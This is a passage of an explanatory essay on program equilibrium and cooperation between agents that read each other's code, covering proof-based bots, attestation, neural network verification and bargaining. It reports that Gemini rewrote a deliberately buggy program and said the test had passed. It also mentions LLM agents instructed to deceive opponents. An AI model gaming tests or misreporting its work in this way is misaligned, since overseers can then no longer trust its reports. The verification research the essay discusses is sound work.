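The farmer could fix the problem by using a stronger theory for the second condition only, such as PA with Con(ZFC) added. Barasz and colleagues point out that strengthening this theory lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe, because the first condition already protects it. If ZFC were inconsistent, the second condition would always be met and PrudentBot would behave like FairBot. But the farmer has to know roughly how strong the keeper's theory is before choosing which theory to use.

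No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal, but found obstacles to each one they considered.

### Proofs that have to fit

A FairBot that searched all possible proofs would never defect, because there are infinitely many to check. A practical version checks every proof of up to k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate.

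The limit on proof length can change whether an agent cooperates. In an example by Critch and colleagues, CUPOD defects against DefectBot if it can search for proofs of up to a billion characters. If the limit is ten characters, it cooperates, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short.

Two FairBots with a limit on proof length cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though it might seem that each would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on until they ran out of space. Critch proved this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) by applying a bounded form of Löb's theorem to FairBot. Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k both cooperate". Suppose a theory S proves that for every large enough k, if P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then P(k) is true.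 Then S proves that P(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

The theorem assumes that S can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as decimal notation does. It also assumes that S can verify a proof with another proof that is at most a constant factor longer. Critch and colleagues consider these properties typical of real proof systems.

Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine (2026) lists it as an open problem for mathematicians in the survey *Math for AI safety*, and adds that one condition of Critch's theorem still has to be established for a specific proof system. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used a specific system based on PA and proved in Lean that two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. This confirms that their system has a threshold, but not that a limit of a million or a billion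 symbols would be enough.

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when a FairBot meets a CUPOD with the same limit, which Critch and colleagues had left as a conjecture. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

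Proving that a search fails can be much harder than proving that it succeeds. Suppose a program searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so in a sound system it finds nothing and defects. "This program defects" is therefore true, but it has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

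This matters for programs like PrudentBot, which have to prove that another program's search will fail. Without a limit on proof length, PrudentBot can do this by adding Con(PA) to its axioms. With a limit, it needs a short proof that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. Pudlák's lower limit on the length of such proofs doesn't rule out a short one. Duclaux and colleagues say it is still unknown whether about n symbols would be enough, and they couldn't settle several of their pairings without an answer. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed a bounded version of PrudentBot as an open problem.

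The search also takes a very long time if the program tries every string, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to their results, so the programs could begin with the proof that they both cooperate. They would then finish in a fraction of a second. This would suit agents who can send each other proofs, because one could find the proof and the other would only need to check it.

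### Which agents could do this?

Critch and colleagues list three abilities that agents need for the results to apply. The agents must have a language that can express numbers and computable functions and can introduce abbreviations. They must be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs. They must also be able to represent those derivations and refer to how much time or space they take. The agents don't need to write formal proofs if some other way of forming beliefs has these features.

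They argue that these abilities belong to general intelligence, because a reasoner without one of them could draw more conclusions by acquiring it. This is plausible for agents who already exchange proofs about programs. But it shows only that capable agents could use the argument, which works only if they submit programs that act on it. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They point out that their agents can exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations.

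The results don't require complete certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With a high enough limit on proof length, two of these programs both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time. If q is 95%, that is at least 90%.

### Running the other program instead

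The keeper's program could also run the farmer's program to predict what it will do. But if each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. Levine describes a solution Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, in which each program has a small chance of acting without running the other.

For example, suppose each program cooperates outright 5% of the time. The rest of the time, it runs the other program on its own code and copies what the other does. When two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. The chain has a 5% chance of stopping at each step, so it contains 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both programs always cooperate.

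Such a program cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so DefectBot can exploit it a little. But the farmer wouldn't gain by submitting DefectBot, because its average payoff would be 5% of 3, or 0.15, instead of 2.

These programs need even less in common than FairBots do. The keeper has to be able to run the farmer's code, but neither side needs any axioms, so it doesn't matter whether ZFC is stronger than PA. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a finished run is itself a proof of what the program does, and a reasoner with any of the theories discussed here could accept that proof.

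According to Levine, supporters of this approach consider it more robust than the one based on Löb's theorem. Oesterheld also argued that running programs takes less computation than searching for proofs, and Critch and colleagues' point about starting with the right proof was a reply to this. But running another agent's program can take as long as that agent takes to decide. If the keeper's program takes all season to decide, the farmer's program can't learn the answer early by running it, whereas a short proof might be available on the first day.

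### Programs and proofs by language models

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs for such games. The researchers first gave the models 239 human-written programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising names like "TitForTat". Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

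In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other in two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, players collected coins on a grid and lost points when their opponent took their coins. Each agent wrote ten programs in a row and could read its opponent's previous program before writing the next. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

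The agents with cooperative instructions lost a few points to the other two kinds. The researchers also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative type and the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the coin game, the agents that only maximised their payoff always took over.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first attempt and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. This makes sense in a game with ten rounds, because a program can respond to its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code. The keeper's program has only one round and can rely only on the code, so the experiment is weak evidence about what language models would do in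 its place. The programs also didn't use formal proofs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code written by language models could meet a standard of safety that a machine can check.

The Lean project by Duclaux and colleagues shows that language models can help with proofs about such programs. The researchers designed the definitions and statements to prove, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months. Lean's checker verified every proof, so it doesn't matter that a language model wrote them. But the programs were short and written in a language designed for the purpose, and the models weren't playing the game themselves.

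Duclaux and colleagues used the results to simulate populations of eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, DefectBot and tit for tat. Starting from random mixtures, every population ended in full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings depended on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, 96% of the populations still ended in full cooperation. The findings depend on which programs they included, although three larger sets gave similar results.

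They then gave each program only partial information about its opponent, as probabilities for which of the eight programs it was. A program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it was willing to cooperate with exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, full cooperation became possible once the information removed between 7% and 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent, depending on the kind of information. With a threshold of 80% and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when 47% of the uncertainty was removed, but full cooperation was possible at 48%. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they knew exactly which program they faced.

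A farmer who has deciphered only part of the keeper's code might therefore still get a deal if the farmer's program accepts some risk of being wrong. But the deciphered part must reveal something about what the keeper's program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each owner can change their program's action without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which here means no water and no grain.

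## Is a shared proof language enough to coordinate?

A proof about the keeper's program is useful to the farmer only if that program will actually operate the gates. Critch and colleagues assume this by letting each agent see the other's true code. Without that assumption, a dishonest keeper could send a safe program, wait until the farmer had checked it, and then install a different one, leaving the farmer with a correct proof about a program that never runs.

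### Is this the program that runs?

The problem is smallest when the farmer owns the computer. *BlockCert* (2025) describes proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that its instructions obey a given safety policy. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the code, so its owner doesn't have to trust the programmer. The farmer still has to trust the checker, the wording of the policy and the description of what each instruction does on that computer. However, the keeper is unlikely to let the farmer's computer control the reservoir.

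If the keeper's computer controls the gates, a special chip inside it can provide evidence of which program is running, a method called hardware attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the code. The farmer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint, so the keeper can't reuse an old signature. If the fingerprint matches the code the farmer read, the farmer knows that someone or something with the key signed it. The farmer has to trust that the manufacturer was honest, that nobody has extracted the key, and that only this computer can move the gates. Strangers may have no manufacturer they both trust.

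The keeper may also want to keep the program secret, because it might reveal how much water is in the reservoir. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose the keeper has coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, and wants to prove this without showing the map:

1. The keeper swaps the colours at random, so that all the red regions might become blue, and puts each region's colour in a locked box.
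2. The farmer picks two neighbouring regions.
3. The keeper opens those two boxes, and the farmer checks that the colours differ.
4. They repeat this with a new random swap.

The farmer sees only two different colours each time, which reveals nothing about the rest of the map. If the keeper had no valid colouring, at least one pair of neighbours would fail the check. On a map with 1,000 borders, the farmer would have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a failing pair each round, so the keeper would have at most about a 2 in a billion chance of passing all 20,000 rounds.

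We can turn many other claims into claims about colouring a map. One is "I have a program with this fingerprint, and a PA proof of at most a million symbols that it is safe." In practice encryption replaces the boxes, so the farmer has to trust that the keeper can't change the contents after encrypting them. The keeper can also prove that each day's instruction to the gates came from the program with that fingerprint. But if the gates don't follow the instruction, the farmer may not find out until the fields flood.

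Finally, the two could build a new machine together and give it control of both the gates and the grain. They can prove that its design is safe before they build it, and each can inspect the parts as they go in. Then neither has to guess what the other's program will do, because there is only one program. Each has to trust their own inspection and trust that the other hasn't kept a second way to open the gates or a hidden store of grain. They also have to agree on what the machine should do.

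With all four methods, someone has to inspect the physical connections, because no proof about code can show what a computer is wired to.

### When the program is a neural network

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Marcellino objects that an advanced agent's "source code" is likely to be a neural network, and that proving things about it may take too much computation. A reader replied that this might not be true of much more advanced systems. The code that runs a neural network can be short, but the network's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and a large network has billions of them.

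Researchers can already prove some things about neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a verifier searches a range of inputs for one that violates a given property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for the whole range. The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change how the network classifies it. A similar proof about a gate controller might cover every water level between 49.9 and 50.1 units, but it wouldn't show what the controller does at 80.

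One way to prove more is to first work out how the network does its task. In this method, called compact proofs, researchers use their explanation of the network to write a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for its performance (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025). In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried it on 151 very small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Each took four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest.

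The researchers found that these networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, and then copy whatever gets the most attention. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less:

| Method of proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
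| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and use the network's structure to cover the rest | 95% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70% | about 2 million |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. These may cancel out when the network runs, but unless the proof shows why, it has to allow for the worst way they could add up. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases compound from one part of a network to the next, until the guarantee is useless.

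Even a guarantee covering 95% of inputs wouldn't satisfy the farmer, because the other 5% might include one that floods the fields. Checking every input would show whether any does, but if the networks took ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ to check.

In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross said he didn't expect useful compact proofs about models such as GPT-4 in their deployed form. He saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change a model to make it easier to interpret, though he expected this to be very difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that such proofs still work only on small models. It also mentions networks that researchers restrict during training so they can convert them into ordinary programs.

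Even if the keeper is a neural network, it may not need a proof about itself, because it can write a short program for the gates and let the farmer check that. This works for a fixed water schedule, but not for a promise to use good judgement in a drought. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that we have to define correct behaviour precisely before we can verify it, and that if we could do that, we probably wouldn't need a neural network.

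### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the farmer has a proof that the program never orders both gates to be open at the same time. The gates take ten minutes to close. At noon the program orders the upper gate to close, and a minute later it orders the lower gate to open. Both gates are then partly open for nine minutes, and the fields flood. The proof is valid, but it covers only the program's orders, and the farmer meant that the gates themselves should never be open together.

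*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (Quinn and von Hippel, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. Someone may define a concept so badly that the theorem becomes trivial. For example, a proof that a translated program behaves like the original may assume that the program stops, which could be what is in doubt. Or someone may prove a simplified version of the program correct when the bugs were in the complicated version. When Quinn and von Hippel asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake, it rewrote the program without the mistake and reported that the test had passed.

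They also point out that it is hard to know how much a description should cover. A program runs on a chip and may control something physical, such as a nuclear reactor. If the theorem leaves these out, the proof may miss a danger. If it includes them, the theorem can become so long that checking whether it is the right one is as hard as checking the program itself. The farmer could add the gates' closing time to the theorem, but would have to think of it first.

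Proof checkers can have faults too. The proof assistant ACL2 lets users mark code as trusted, and Quinn and von Hippel show how someone could use this to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Another proof assistant, Agda, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of ways to prove a contradiction. These problems seem easier to fix than a badly chosen theorem. One reader of their post replied that Lean's weaknesses come from its developers' lack of effort, and that its kernel, the small core that checks proofs, has no known holes. Another pointed to a newer Lean tool designed to resist deliberate attacks. The farmer can also run several independent checkers, but they would all accept the proof about the gates.

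Quinn and von Hippel are still optimistic about using proofs to make software secure, and think much of the work is finding out what people want and testing whether a formal statement captures it. People can do this by asking questions and trying examples. This is harder between strangers, who may not know which facts the other takes for granted.

### Too many agreements

Even if the code is genuine and every theorem is exactly what both sides meant, they may still have too many possible agreements to choose from. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibrium, which covers any outcome that the players could bring about by choosing their actions, possibly at random. If the outcome gives each player at least as much as they could get when the other does their worst to them, then some pair of programs in equilibrium produces it.

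In the earlier game with water and grain, each side can get at least 0 whatever the other does. If the keeper's program always releases the water and the farmer's ships the grain only 40% of the time, the keeper gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average, and the farmer gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. Like CliqueBot, each program can enforce this arrangement by defecting against any code except the one it expects. The same method works for the reverse arrangement, which gives the keeper 2.6 and the farmer 0.2, and for all the arrangements in between.

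So reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine the terms. Critch and colleagues note that Adam Tauman Kalai and others proved a similar folk theorem in which the owners choose their programs at random and can decide whether to reveal them.

For a simpler case, suppose that the keeper and the farmer discover a spring. All of its water would be worth 10 to the farmer or 4 to the keeper, and a share is worth the same fraction of that. If their demands add up to more than the whole spring, they block each other's channels and both get nothing. Three reasonable rules divide the water in three different ways:

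| Rule | Farmer's share | Keeper's share | Farmer's gain | Keeper's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the total gain as large as possible | all | none | 10 | 0 |
| Make the product of the gains as large as possible | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 2 |
| Make the gains equal | 2/7 | 5/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

If the farmer's share is x, the product of the gains is 10x × 4(1 − x), which is largest when x is 1/2. The gains are equal when 10x = 4(1 − x), so x is 2/7 and the keeper's share is 5/7. If the farmer follows the product rule and demands 1/2 while the keeper follows the equality rule and demands 5/7, their demands add up to 17/14 of the spring and both get nothing.

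Each of them can prove that their own calculation is correct. They can also prove theorems about the rules. In 1950 John Nash showed that only the product rule meets four conditions:

- No other division is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- The units in which we measure each side's gains make no difference.
- Removing options that the rule wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

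The equality rule fails the third condition. If we multiplied all the keeper's numbers by ten, the keeper's share would fall from 5/7 to 1/5. The farmer and the keeper can disagree about whether this is a flaw without either making a mistake in logic. The farmer can argue that nothing about the water has changed, so the division shouldn't change either. The keeper can reply that if the numbers measure something comparable, such as days of survival, it makes sense to care who gets more of them.

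*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes normative disagreement, in which agents differ over the principle for choosing between outcomes that would benefit both sides. In one example, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. Maximising the total payoff means choosing B, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff means choosing S. Maximising the product of their average payoffs means choosing between B and S by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

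This problem disappears if the game is the same for both players. Every impartial rule then recommends treating them alike, for example by tossing a fair coin. Impartial rules can also exclude some outcomes in unequal games. If one outcome gives the players 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11, no impartial rule recommends the second. But several reasonable outcomes often remain.

Stastny and colleagues found that learning algorithms that normally produce cooperation failed in unequal games where different rules favour different outcomes. Agents that could switch between rules cooperated significantly more. For example, if the farmer accepts either the total or the product, and the keeper accepts either the product or equality, they can settle on the product. But an agent that accepts many rules is easy to exploit, because a stubborn opponent can insist on whichever of those rules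 it prefers. The researchers found no way to avoid this trade-off. Agents could use another rule to choose between them, such as a coin toss, but they could disagree about that rule too.

### Racing to commit

A shared proof language can make bargaining worse. Suppose the farmer submits a program that demands 9/10 of the spring and proves that the program can never accept less. A keeper who reads the proof before choosing a program gains 0.4 by accepting and nothing by demanding more than 1/10, so the keeper does best to accept. Without the proof, the keeper might have suspected a bluff.

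The keeper could do the same thing first, so each has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. If both commit to demanding 9/10, both get nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem in 2019. Thinking carefully takes time, so agents can gain an advantage by committing before they have thought about the consequences, or even before they know who they are dealing with.

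The keeper could commit in advance to rejecting greedy demands, which would remove the farmer's reason to make them. This helps only if the farmer learns of the keeper's commitment before committing too. The two may also disagree about what counts as greedy. A farmer who considers 1/2 fair might reject a demand that the keeper considers modest.

A softer policy limits the damage from honest disagreement. Suppose the keeper demands 5/7, which would give each of them 2.86. The keeper should gain only 2 under the farmer's rule. The farmer can accept with a probability just under 70%. The keeper then gains slightly less than 2 on average and would have done better to ask for half. The farmer also gains nearly 2 on average, compared with nothing if they had fought over the spring. They still lose the deal about 30% of the time, because a farmer who always accepted would be easy to exploit.

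### Can honest agents disagree?

Different beliefs can also prevent a deal. Suppose that if talks fail, the keeper and the farmer will fight for the spring and the winner will take all of it. If each is 70% sure of winning, each wants at least 70% of the water, and no division can satisfy both. If they agreed that the farmer had a 60% chance, a 60:40 split would give each what they expected from fighting, without the harm of a fight.

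In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two agents can't disagree like this if they start with the same prior, update it correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that both know them, and so on. The estimates must then be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

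For example, suppose there are nine equally likely weather patterns, and patterns 3 and 4 bring drought. The keeper's instruments show whether the pattern is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The farmer's groups are 1–4, 5–8 and 9 alone. Each knows how the other's instruments work but not what they show. The real pattern is 1.

1. The keeper knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and announces a 1/3 chance of drought. The farmer can't learn anything new from this.
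2. The farmer knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and announces 1/2. The keeper learns that it isn't 5 or higher.
3. The keeper announces 1/3 again. If the keeper's instruments had shown 4–6, the keeper would now know that it was 4 and would have announced 1. The farmer therefore rules out 4.
4. The farmer announces 1/3.

Aaronson (2004) proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that such conversations don't have to be very long. For two agents to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, regardless of how much the agents know. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages of two bits each.

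To see why, take the square of the latest estimate and average it over all situations, weighted by their prior probability. This average can't exceed 1. Whenever the next estimate differs from the latest by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the average rises by at least δε², so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

Conversations between rational agents who share a prior would be unlike ours. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice says 90%. Most people in Alice's position would expect Bob to raise his estimate a little after hearing hers. If she and Bob are rational and share a prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average.

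Calculating the estimates is harder than sending them. Aaronson showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal ones so closely that nobody could tell them apart by their messages and what they know. But the time this takes grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1, and he admits that the method isn't practical. Agreement also doesn't make the estimates accurate, because a bad prior can skew both agents' estimates in the same way.

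The most doubtful assumption is that the agents share a prior. Aaronson discusses an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that defends it by asking people what made their priors differ. If it was a teacher, they had the same prior before they met that teacher and should treat the lessons as evidence. Once they treat all their experiences this way, only their genes can explain the difference, and it is hard to justify trusting an opinion you would have rejected if born with different genes.

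This argument is weaker for the keeper and the farmer, who have no common ancestor and so may never have had the same prior. They might still admit that their priors are arbitrary, but they wouldn't know which prior to adopt instead. Preferring simpler hypotheses wouldn't settle it either, since which hypotheses are simpler depends on the language used to state them.

### What would a stranger pick?

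People often coordinate without settling their differences. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. The most popular place was the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. Schelling thought focal points also matter when people can talk, because each bargainer has to guess where the other will stop giving way.

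But the people he asked lived in New Haven, where trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. The keeper and the farmer share no such experience. If focal points depend on local habits, they are just another kind of convention.

Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, argues that some focal points are much more general. He imagines asking beings from every kind of successful civilisation the same question. They can't communicate, and it is common knowledge that they are all trying to give the most common answer. A small advantage for one answer can then become a large one, because everyone expects everyone else to choose whichever answer is slightly more likely.

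One of Critch's questions is whether stealing is good or bad. He defines stealing as taking resources without permission in a way that upsets stable expectations about who controls them. Any civilisation needs some expectations of this kind to make plans, so it is much easier to see how one could flourish with a norm against stealing than with a norm in favour of it. Critch expects beings who are trying to match each other's answers to notice this and say "bad". By similar reasoning, he expects them to say that mutually beneficial trade is good.

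He doesn't claim that they would all behave accordingly. A civilisation could recognise that "stealing is bad" is the focal answer and steal anyway. He also admits that a simple argument can point to the wrong answer. Suppose 20% of the population favours "bad" and 10% favours "good", both for simple reasons, while 70% favours "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who can't follow that reason may guess "bad", even though "good" is the most common answer.

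Critch answers the objection that he is projecting human intuitions onto aliens by saying that his argument starts from what civilisations need in order to function, not from what particular aliens might value. The answer may also depend on which beings we include. Critch suggests starting with any broad population, asking its members which populations they would consider broad, averaging their answers and repeating the process. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would survive this process. But he hasn't shown that the process settles, and Müller's similar attempt to find a natural universal machine failed because the random walk it used didn't settle.

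Critch's examples are more general than a railway station, but they are yes-or-no questions with a large difference between the two answers. The keeper and the farmer already agree that they should share the spring, but they still need to settle on a number. "Equal shares" could mean equal amounts of water or equal gains. Even an equal split of the water is ambiguous, because if the spring flows faster in winter, half the days may not provide half the water. Equal volumes might stand out to a farmer who measures water in buckets, and equal days to a keeper who plans by the calendar. So focal points may help strangers agree to cooperate, but which terms stand out still depends on how each side describes the situation.

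### Managing without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think it is a mistake to expect agreement at all. They criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would reach the same beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, because we get a consistent theory whether we accept it or reject it. They prefer to reject it, since many human disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think.

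They also doubt that one way of reasoning is best for every subject. Different communities accept different things as good evidence, such as experiments, sacred texts or the judgement of elders. They warn that long chains of abstract argument can contain hidden errors and depend heavily on small differences in definitions. Outsiders therefore have good reason to distrust such arguments, and more reason the longer they are.

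This is a strong objection to expecting the keeper and the farmer to reason their way to one fair division. It is weaker as a claim about every kind of question, as Leibo and colleagues intend it. A proof checker can find a faulty step in a proof of a million lines as reliably as in a proof of ten, and its result doesn't depend on which community runs it. The remaining risk is in the definitions and axioms. Leibo and colleagues' evidence also comes from people, who have never reasoned under ideal conditions, so it can't show what would happen if they did, though the keeper and the farmer won't have ideal conditions either.

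Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together through conventions, norms and institutions that let people live with their disagreements. For example, someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because they accept the procedure. Others obey rules out of self-interest or habit, or because the state forces them to. Strangers with no common history share no courts, habits or state, so they would have to start with self-interest.

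The keeper and the farmer could begin with a procedure in which the farmer divides the spring into two shares and the keeper chooses one. Each can prove in advance that they can get at least half the water, whatever the other does. They only need to accept the procedure, not agree on what is fair. But a keeper who favours equal gains can also prove that a sensible farmer will make the shares equal, leaving the keeper with 1/2 instead of 5/7. The keeper might accept this because a gain of 2 is better than nothing, but the farmer would have the same reason to accept 2/7.
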